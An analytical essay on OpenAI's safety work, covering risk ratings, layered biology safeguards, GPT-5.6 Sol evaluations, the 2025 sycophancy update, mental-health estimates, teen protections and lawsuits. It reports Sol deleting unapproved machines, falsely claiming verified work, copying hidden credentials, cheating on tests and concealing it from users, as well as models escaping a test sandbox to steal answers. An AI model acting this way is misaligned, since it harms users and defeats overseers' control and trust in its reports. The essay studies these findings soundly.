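Futurism replied that OpenAI was "bragging" about how advanced its models were. Such a warning does advertise a product's power, but OpenAI was not the only company to give one. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*, noted that Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. OpenAI also soon acted on its warning in a way that made its product less useful to some biologists.

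### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, launched on 17 July 2025, could search the web, operate a browser and run programs to complete a task. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it was treating the agent as High capability in biology despite having no definitive evidence for the rating.

The automatic test results would not have required the decision. A version of the model trained not to refuse did better than earlier models on questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, but worse than the typical expert, who scored 42%. It showed no improvement on a virology test. No model reached the experts' consensus score of 80% on a test of practical knowledge that researchers rarely write down.

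Outside experts were more worried. SecureBio chose ten very hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature, and the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. It also partly completed a task that involved evading an established control to obtain a pathogen. Two virologists who red-teamed it for about ten hours found that it could combine background reading, experimental design and practical help in one request, giving a malicious user a clearer path.

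OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to use the model for three to five hours each. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could reduce days of research to minutes. But it made mistakes that could waste months of a partly trained user's work and thousands of dollars. The experts believed that a complete beginner would still need laboratory skills, and that the greater danger was a novice with money and persistence.

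OpenAI based its decision on accumulated small improvements. Earlier models had been close to High, and each new one was only slightly better, so OpenAI could have missed the threshold if it had waited for a large jump. This is a good answer to the problem of gradual increases in risk, which Wallace and colleagues raised a few weeks later.

The rating meant that OpenAI needed several layers of protection. It trained the agent to refuse to give any help with weapons or detailed instructions for research that could easily be misused. A fast program checked whether each message concerned biology. If it did, a reasoning model checked whether the user could see the answer. Staff and automatic systems looked for suspicious accounts to ban, and OpenAI offered selected researchers a reward for reporting jailbreaks.

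| Layer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own training | Hard prompts by biologists trying to break it | 87.9% of answers safe |
| Biology filter | Finding conversations about biology | 96.0% found |
| Reasoning monitor | Finding dangerous content among hard examples | 83.8% found |

None of these layers was near perfect on its own, but a rough calculation shows that they are stronger together. If their failures were independent, the filter and the monitor would both catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of dangerous answers and miss the other 20%. The model would produce an unsafe answer to 12.1% of the hard prompts, so unsafe answers to 0.121 × 0.196, or about 2.4%, of those prompts would get through. The real figure could be higher, because a trick that works on the model may also work on the monitor. It would be far lower for ordinary requests, since OpenAI chose these examples for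 their difficulty.

Even so, one success in about forty attempts by a skilled attacker falls well short of Heidecke's standard. OpenAI's case was that making a weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions, giving its staff time to notice and ban the user. That is plausible for a novice who needs constant help, but less reassuring about an expert who needs only one missing detail. OpenAI said it had also tried to reduce that danger.

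The safeguards also hindered honest users. More than a third of the hard examples that the monitor flagged were acceptable. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more of the dangerous examples, and planned to give approved researchers a less restricted version.

Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, defended the precaution in Fortune (2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, praised it in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers but had questions about how well the safeguards would work. A more critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, faulted OpenAI for not saying whether its security met the High standard and for not discussing the risk of misalignment. The praise seems fair for the rating itself, but the criticism about security also matters because OpenAI's filters would not apply to a stolen copy of the model.

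### The first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI's models took longer to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. In November 2025 OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for writing software, below High but expected later models to cross the threshold soon. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reported that OpenAI repeated the warning in December.

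OpenAI tests models' hacking ability in three ways. Models solve hacking puzzles written for professionals, attack real web applications with known flaws, and try to break into a simulated company network. These tests measure whether a model can find a flaw, exploit flaws consistently, and carry out a whole attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three.

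GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the puzzles and only slightly better on the web applications, scoring 90% compared with 87%. But the older model had not been consistent enough to be rated High. OpenAI also stressed that passing the tests was necessary but not sufficient, since its simulated networks had no defenders and were tidier than real ones.

Sam Altman wrote on X that the model was OpenAI's first to reach a High rating for cybersecurity, Fortune (2026) reported. The evidence was mixed, as Irregular, a security company that tested the model, found it strong on individual tasks but unable to complete any of the company's realistic attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the rating as a conservative choice.

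Critics soon said that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires for models rated High. OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only when a model can also work alone for long periods, an ability GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*).

The framework gives some support to both sides. OpenAI describes the danger as hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but its list of required safeguards includes those against misalignment without that condition. The critics' reading seems more natural, because a company should not need to guess which half of a rule applies. OpenAI could at least have corrected the wording, but it was still using the same text in July.

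### GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 consisted of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 with a limited preview and wrote that the US government had asked the company to begin with a small group of trusted partners. The general release followed with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, the day before Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving.

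All three models were rated High in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the family scored above OpenAI's warning level on three of the four tests for High and none of the three tests for Critical. In cybersecurity, OpenAI found that Sol and Terra could discover flaws and build parts of an attack but could not carry out a full attack on a well-defended target without help.

The most troubling findings were about misalignment. To predict how Sol would behave as a programmer, OpenAI took the openings of real coding sessions by its staff and had both Sol and GPT-5.5 continue them in a simulated environment. A monitoring program graded each continuation from 0 to 4 for severity. The simulation was fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

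Sol took more severity 3 actions than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission or turning off a monitoring system. OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used Sol for real work. It called the overall rate low but did not give the rate in the text, which makes that judgment hard to check.

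In one reported example, a user allowed Sol to delete three remote machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them, which may have lost unsaved work. In another case, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. It also searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine to keep a job running.

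Other measures gave a mixed picture:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Score for not overwriting users' work | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Tried to cheat in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests | 15% | 12% |
| Continued sabotage that had already begun, in the same institute's tests | 1% | 1% |
| Obeyed instructions to alter the form of a long chain of thought | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, in Apollo Research's tests | 43% | 16% |

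Sol also misrepresented its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in simulated ChatGPT conversations, so it seems to have been worse mainly as an agent on long coding tasks. OpenAI suspected that training it to be more persistent was partly responsible. A more persistent model will finish more work, but it may also try to get around security restrictions.

The small increase in control over the chain of thought was important because a model that can shape its written reasoning when told to may one day be able to hide a plan from a monitor. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Sol often described a strategy in its reasoning as cheating, then played it down or left it out when reporting to the user. Monitors that read the reasoning still worked well, while those that saw only Sol's actions were much less reliable.

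OpenAI gave several reasons for going ahead, including that the serious actions were rare and that it had never seen Sol reach severity 4, which means acting as part of a wider misaligned plan. It warned that results from its staff's long coding sessions might not apply to the public, and advised users to supervise the model. The British institute found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging safety research unprompted. Apollo Research found no evidence that Sol was substantially more likely than earlier models to scheme in a catastrophic way.

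OpenAI also thought that releasing GPT-5.6 would help companies repair their software before attackers caught up, because in its tests the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. The cybersecurity protections for Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and OpenAI had spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for jailbreaks. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards before OpenAI judged them sufficient.

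These reasons make a reasonable case that GPT-5.6 would not cause a catastrophe through misuse, but a weaker case on misalignment. Under the framework, more severe misbehaviour alone does not block a release, so OpenAI had no published limit for Sol to exceed. It could have set a maximum rate for severity 3 actions in advance, as it does with scores on biology tests, and delayed the release if Sol exceeded it.

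In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz concluded that Sol was too willing to override users' restrictions and had a problem with lying. He noted that Micah Carroll of OpenAI also found its coding behaviour concerning, and he gave the company credit for drawing attention to it. The credit is deserved, because OpenAI published an account of Sol deleting the wrong machines, which a company interested only in promoting its model would probably have left out.

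### Tests that the company chooses and reports

Although OpenAI's reports are candid, the company has a conflict of interest in producing them. It selects the tests, sets most of the passing scores, interprets the results and writes the public account. It may also withhold details, sometimes for good reason, since a full description of its defences would help attackers.

OpenAI keeps changing its measures, which can improve a test but also makes it difficult for readers to follow the risk from one model to the next. In 2025 it replaced its set of hacking puzzles with a harder one on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower, so older results were no longer comparable. On the test of faulty laboratory procedures, it described a score of 54% as the experts' consensus in the reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, but as the 80th percentile of experts in the report on GPT-5.6.

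METR found that Sol cheated so often on its software tasks that METR did not consider its main result reliable. METR judged from other evidence, including incidents OpenAI had reported to it, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. The rating for self-improvement may well be right, but METR's main result, one of the best-known outside measurements, could not be used to confirm it.

Outside testers also depend on the access they get. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed so that it answered after one short step, and its scores on two tests fell below o3's. The UK AI Security Institute could read Sol's full reasoning but not that of the older models, which weakened its comparisons. Outside findings are also not always published. When the American and British institutes tested o1's biological abilities, only the American findings were published, according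 to NIST.

About two weeks after the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a closed test environment. The models had used a flaw unknown to the software's makers to reach the internet, then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several safety experts told Nolan that this looked like Critical ability, which should have stopped development.

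The breach does not prove that OpenAI rated Sol wrongly, because the other model was more capable and may have done the hardest parts. The definition of Critical is also demanding. The founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thought the models met it on a plain reading, but conceded that the requirement for flaws "of all severity levels" made this debatable. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the rating, but promised a technical report after a review overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

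## What public use revealed about flattery, mental health and young users

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them even when this was bad for them, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Most of OpenAI's launch tests focus on a different problem, misuse by people who intend it. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May 2024, before Heidecke ran Safety Systems, but it kept retraining the model, and he was head of the group when this update came out. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

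### The update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each combined many small training changes that staff had first tested separately. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each of these changes had looked good alone, but together they seem to have made the model sycophantic.

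One change was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The weight of each reward affects what the model learns, as with rule-based rewards. A simplified example with two rewards and invented scores shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a user asks what the model thinks of a bad business plan:

| Answer | Main reward | User approval | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
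|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Giving user approval more weight shifts the higher reward from honest criticism to flattery, although nobody intended to train the model to flatter. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small share of users tried the new version. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though it had written in its Model Spec that models should avoid it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it,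 and later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gave a less favorable account of the decision, based on interviews for The New York Times with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users of the new version, known inside the company as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, found that HH praised users and prolonged conversations too readily. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

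OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. If the employees are right, the company had a specific warning and overrode it. Either way, it had a reason to delay the update and no urgent need to release it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained about the flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also found more serious faults, such as fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. On Sunday night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

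The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. HH was in general use for only a few days, so the rollback could have solved only part of the problem.

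OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and users liked the model. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce the known limitations of even small updates. This was an improvement, since the Preparedness Framework does not cover such faults. But OpenAI did not say how much misbehaviour would stop a launch, so it is hard to tell whether it kept its promise. Fourteen months later, it released GPT-5.6 Sol knowing that it took seriously unwelcome actions more often than its predecessor.

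It is unclear how much Heidecke's group was to blame. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and Model Behavior was probably outside Safety Systems. OpenAI has not named who approved the launch. But Safety Systems was responsible for much of OpenAI's safety testing, so it probably shares the blame for the lack of a sycophancy test.

### Early evidence of harm to vulnerable users

OpenAI's staff worried about emotional dependence on chatbots long before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, some of them objected to the company supplying its technology to Replika, an app whose users often fell in love with their artificial companions. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the company's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable,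 it was foreseen".

In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. ChatGPT's new, humanlike voice made no difference to users' mental and social outcomes, though the researchers had expected it to. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often.

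In March 2025, Altman and other leaders began receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT had revealed mysteries of the universe to them. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress, so the company did not know how common such conversations were.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The problem was therefore much more serious than irritating compliments, though cases found by reporters cannot show how common such crises are or how many would have happened without the chatbot.

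In June 2025 Heidecke gave an internal talk at OpenAI about his team's work to make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. He said colleagues later approached him at lunch or wrote to him about difficult experiences their friends and relatives had had. In August OpenAI changed the default model to GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusions more often.

Outside tests support the claim that GPT-5 was safer. In October, psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems and giving advice suited to a particular condition, but that it failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to people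 who felt addicted to chatbots.

### The October 2025 figures

OpenAI updated GPT-5 again in October and published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares into people, using the company's figure of 800 million weekly users:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
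|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for messages also includes implicit signs. Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The numbers cover a single week, and the total over a year would be much larger if different people show these signs in different weeks.

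Heidecke's team made the estimates by analysing a sample of conversations, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI wrote taxonomies of these problems and of good and bad answers, and checked them with clinicians. An automatic system flagged conversations that seemed to match.

The estimates are uncertain mainly because the conversations are rare. Suppose that 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 999 by mistake. Counting the flags would give a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true rate. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its own. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI accepted that it had to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases, and warned that its estimates could change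 materially.

The measured improvements in the model's answers varied greatly with the method:

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and related problems | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in bad answers in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in bad answers as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good answers in automatic tests, August version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
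| Good answers in automatic tests, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |

A bad answer here is one that does not fully follow OpenAI's policy or that clinicians judged undesirable, though it is not necessarily dangerous. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the automatic tests and the clinicians' ratings, so the failure rates in both are much higher than in ordinary use.

The clinicians' ratings are the most convincing evidence, and they show the smallest gains. OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train the model and to score it automatically, so a model that had learned the company's rules would do well even if the rules were poor, whereas clinicians could apply their own judgment. The evaluations used different test conversations and different older models for comparison, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but a 39% fall still leaves more than half the bad answers.

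More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part. Some wrote ideal answers for training, others rated the models or gave general advice, and some could do more than one of these jobs. The raters assessed more than 1,800 answers and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI called fair. Random disagreement would usually hide a real improvement rather than create a false one, but it does show that experts haven't settled on what makes a good answer.

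OpenAI also tested long conversations, where it had admitted its safeguards could weaken. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a difficult set of these conversations. An OpenAI notice about its mental health work describes new tests that simulate long conversations, which better match how many of the reported crises developed.

### Heidecke's explanation and the critics

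Heidecke presented the update as a way to get people help sooner. Futurism quotes him telling Wired that more people in a crisis than before "might be able to be directed to professional help", or might get it earlier. He spoke of this as a hope, and OpenAI's figures do not show whether it happened, because they measure only what ChatGPT wrote.

He acknowledged this gap in an interview with Platformer. OpenAI was exploring ways to connect users with mental health experts, or to give them a button to reach a crisis line or an emergency contact. He also wanted ChatGPT to use its memory of past conversations to understand why a person was struggling. This could help with patterns that develop slowly, although OpenAI had said after the April episode that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. The company later planned a "trusted contact" feature that would let adults choose someone for ChatGPT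 to notify.

According to Raicu's commentary on chatbot psychosis, Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, published an opinion article in The New York Times the day after the figures came out. He wanted the company to prove that it had dealt with the problem. The figures did not prove this, because OpenAI gave no earlier estimates of how many users were in distress. Platformer asked OpenAI to publish new estimates within six months to a year.

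OpenAI announced that it would test every future model for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. These tests would make it easier to compare models, but the company warned that later measurements might not be comparable with the first ones.

Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk. Studies suggest that 5–15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, far more than the 0.07% who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The numbers measure different things, since a person can be vulnerable without being in a crisis. The larger group also matters when a company decides how agreeable to make its chatbot, because constant agreement might push some vulnerable people into delusion.

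The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused most of this distress. Platformer points out that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Any product with 800 million weekly users would have many users in crisis. To judge ChatGPT's effect, OpenAI would need to know whether these people got better or worse after using it, which its estimates don't measure.

Heidecke's team also faced a commercial conflict, because it was trying to reduce unhealthy attachment to a product that other teams wanted people to use more often. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Altman said in mid-October that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. That month, Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the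 end of the year. The safety and commercial aims do not always conflict, since a warm answer can help a distressed person, but they did in April, when OpenAI chose the more popular model.

### HealthBench

OpenAI had already worked with doctors on a wider test of medical answers, HealthBench, which it released in May 2025. According to The Decoder, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, on subjects from emergency medicine to global health. For each conversation, doctors wrote criteria for a good answer, about 48,000 criteria in all. GPT-4.1 checks answers against these criteria, which cover qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clear communication.

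An OpenAI chart gives these scores, including those of the two gpt-oss models that it released that August:

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% |
| o3-mini | 37.8% | 4.0% |
| o4-mini | 50.1% | 17.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | 10.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6% | 30.0% |

The scores show a large improvement over GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Shah, an outside researcher, called criteria written by physicians "a very good way" to evaluate answers and praised OpenAI for releasing the data.

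OpenAI also reported that its latest models outperformed doctors on HealthBench. The test measures written replies to set conversations, so the result is little evidence of how well a model would examine a patient or notice what the patient leaves out. HealthBench is better for comparing models with each other than with doctors. OpenAI later worked with clinicians in the same way to build its mental health tests.

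### Andrea Vallone and the model policy team

Andrea Vallone's team researched how a model should respond when users show early signs of mental illness or of relying too heavily on a chatbot, which she called "a question with almost no established precedents" (Field, 2026, *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*). A crisis line may be right for someone in immediate danger but useless to someone who has slowly stopped seeing friends.

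Vallone left at the end of 2025 and had joined Anthropic by mid-January. Her team temporarily reported to Heidecke, which made him more directly responsible for the rules on ChatGPT's most sensitive conversations while several families were suing OpenAI and the company was writing new rules for teenagers. OpenAI had lost the person who knew the subject best, but it kept the taxonomies and tests, so it did not have to start again.

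### Protections for minors

OpenAI introduced its main protections for teenagers in four steps, the last of them after Heidecke left:

| Date | Protection | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls | A parent links an account to a teenager's, limits features and hours of use, and may receive an alert about acute distress |
| 18 December 2025 | Under-18 principles in the Model Spec | Written rules for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17 |
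| 20 January 2026 | Age prediction | A program estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies extra protections |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Combines these protections with study tools, reminders to take breaks and alerts about eating disorders |

OpenAI announced in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that the controls were available to all ChatGPT users. If the system detects that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, they contact the parents by email, text message and phone notification. Human review should reduce false alarms, which could frighten families and make teenagers less willing to talk.

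The Model Spec rules for young users, announced in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), apply more widely than parental controls, which protect only teenagers whose parents use them. By August 2026, the rules barred ChatGPT from suggesting that it had personal feelings for a young user or taking part in sexual or violent role-play. Such rules address emotional reliance more directly than a filter for explicit content does.

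Either protection works only if OpenAI knows which users are young. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a way to apply safeguards to teenagers who have not given their real age. The prediction is based on the account's age, hours of use, topics of conversation and the user's stated age. Adults mistaken for teenagers can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) linked the system to OpenAI's plan to allow adult content. Age prediction was therefore both a way to protect children and a condition for offering adults riskier content.

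The best outside evidence on these protections is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). The institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran its tests in July and early August 2026 and repeated them after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

ChatGPT was good at refusing plainly harmful requests. It refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It was worse at recognising that a teenager needed help. After the August launch, it failed to suggest outside help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. It also scored below the institute's 95% standard on three of the five most serious harms. Some results were worse than before the launch.

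Parental alerts performed worst in the tests. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, in some cases for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Age prediction also failed, as accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after the user claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

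OpenAI disputed both findings. It said, as Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids*, that linking a parent's account can take several hours and that much of the testing took place before linking was complete. Age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately uses several signals, so a user's own statement of their age is not enough. During that time, users get some added protection, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI also said that it was showing crisis lines to under-18 users more often.

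OpenAI's reply about alerts is plausible. Accounts with weeks of history had certainly finished linking, so their alerts fit both OpenAI's explanation and the institute's. Repeating the test on new accounts a day after linking them would show which explanation is right. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who sets up the controls because of an urgent worry may get no alert for several hours, when it could matter most.

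The answer on crisis lines is weaker, because showing them more often does not reveal how many teenagers needed one and did not get it. The institute's judgment of who needed help can also be disputed, but the institute at least tried to count the missed cases.

Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) disclosed. The institute says it keeps full editorial control. A donor's influence would more likely soften a verdict on OpenAI than make it this harsh.

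The findings reflect only partly on Heidecke's work. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens after he left, but built it on parental controls and age prediction from his time as head. The most serious reported failures were in those two features. OpenAI as a whole deserves the credit or blame for the features, since it did not credit Safety Systems alone in its announcements.

### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the death of their teenage son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024, began discussing suicide with it in March 2025, and died by suicide in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. They also report that it gave him practical information about a method shortly before his death. His parents say it acted as his "suicide coach",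 according to PolitiFact.

The Raines later also alleged that OpenAI had shortened safety testing and weakened its protections against self-harm to keep users engaged. According to the amended complaint, as Platformer described it, OpenAI instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user discussed self-harm. The wording alone does not establish whether the instruction was meant to keep distressed users from feeling abandoned if the chatbot stopped replying, or to keep people talking.

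OpenAI offered the Raines its "deepest sympathies" and acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It also asked them for a list of attendees at their son's memorial and for videos and eulogies, a request their lawyers called intentional harassment.

Seven more parties sued OpenAI in November 2025, with claims including wrongful death and negligence. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue. It accused OpenAI and Altman of releasing ChatGPT while knowing it was harmful, and sought civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13 (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). Florida also alleged that the company suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Later that month,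 Fortune (2026) reported that a group of state attorneys general was also investigating OpenAI.

On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued: West Virginia, Nebraska, Montana, Kansas, Iowa, Idaho, Arkansas and Arizona. All of their attorneys general were Republicans except Arizona's, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states sued under consumer protection laws, so it matters whether OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people to kill themselves and helped users plan violence. They also accuse OpenAI of creating the "cyberhacking agents" that broke into other companies.

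These complaints mix facts that OpenAI has admitted with claims that a court would have to decide:

| Claim | Evidence apart from the complaints |
|---|---|
| OpenAI released a flattering update despite testers' doubts | OpenAI admitted this in May 2025 |
| ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations | OpenAI acknowledged this after the Raines sued |
| OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety | Employees say user metrics decided the April launch, but this does not prove a general policy |
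| OpenAI knowingly deceived the public about the danger | Staff had raised concerns since 2020, but what its leaders knew and intended is in dispute |
| ChatGPT caused particular deaths | Conversations can show what it wrote, but not what would have happened without it |

The suits cover a longer period than Heidecke's time as head. Claims about the tests before GPT-4o's launch concern decisions made under Weng. Heidecke was in charge in the spring of 2025, when the conversations in the Raine case became dangerous and OpenAI released the sycophantic updates.

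OpenAI answered the eight states by citing its "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It conceded that no system is perfect and asked for industry-wide rules. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all the incidents in the complaints may date from before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. The states replied that it was far from clear that the current version was any less dangerous.

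## The July 2026 reorganisation and what was said about his departure

Heidecke told OpenAI's staff in the week of 6 July 2026 that he was leaving, and Wired published the news on Friday 10 July. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 is dated the day before. Two other senior people also announced that week that they were leaving. One of them worked on safety too, which led to some confusion about who was leaving when.

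Mark Chen, the chief research officer, set out a new structure in a staff memo that Zeff saw. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, would run Safety Systems as interim head and report to Glaese. OpenAI was looking for a permanent head, according to The Next Web.

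OpenAI therefore kept Heidecke's post but put another manager above it. Some coverage was unclear about this. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the role, but also named Jain as Heidecke's interim successor.

### His last day

24 July was the last day of Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, though some accounts give it as Heidecke's. The mistake probably began with the headline of Chang (2026), *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*. The article reported on 9 July that one of OpenAI's "top safety and policy executives" would leave on 24 July, but its summary did not name the executive. A reader who saw the headline after Wired's story could easily take the "safety chief" to be Heidecke.

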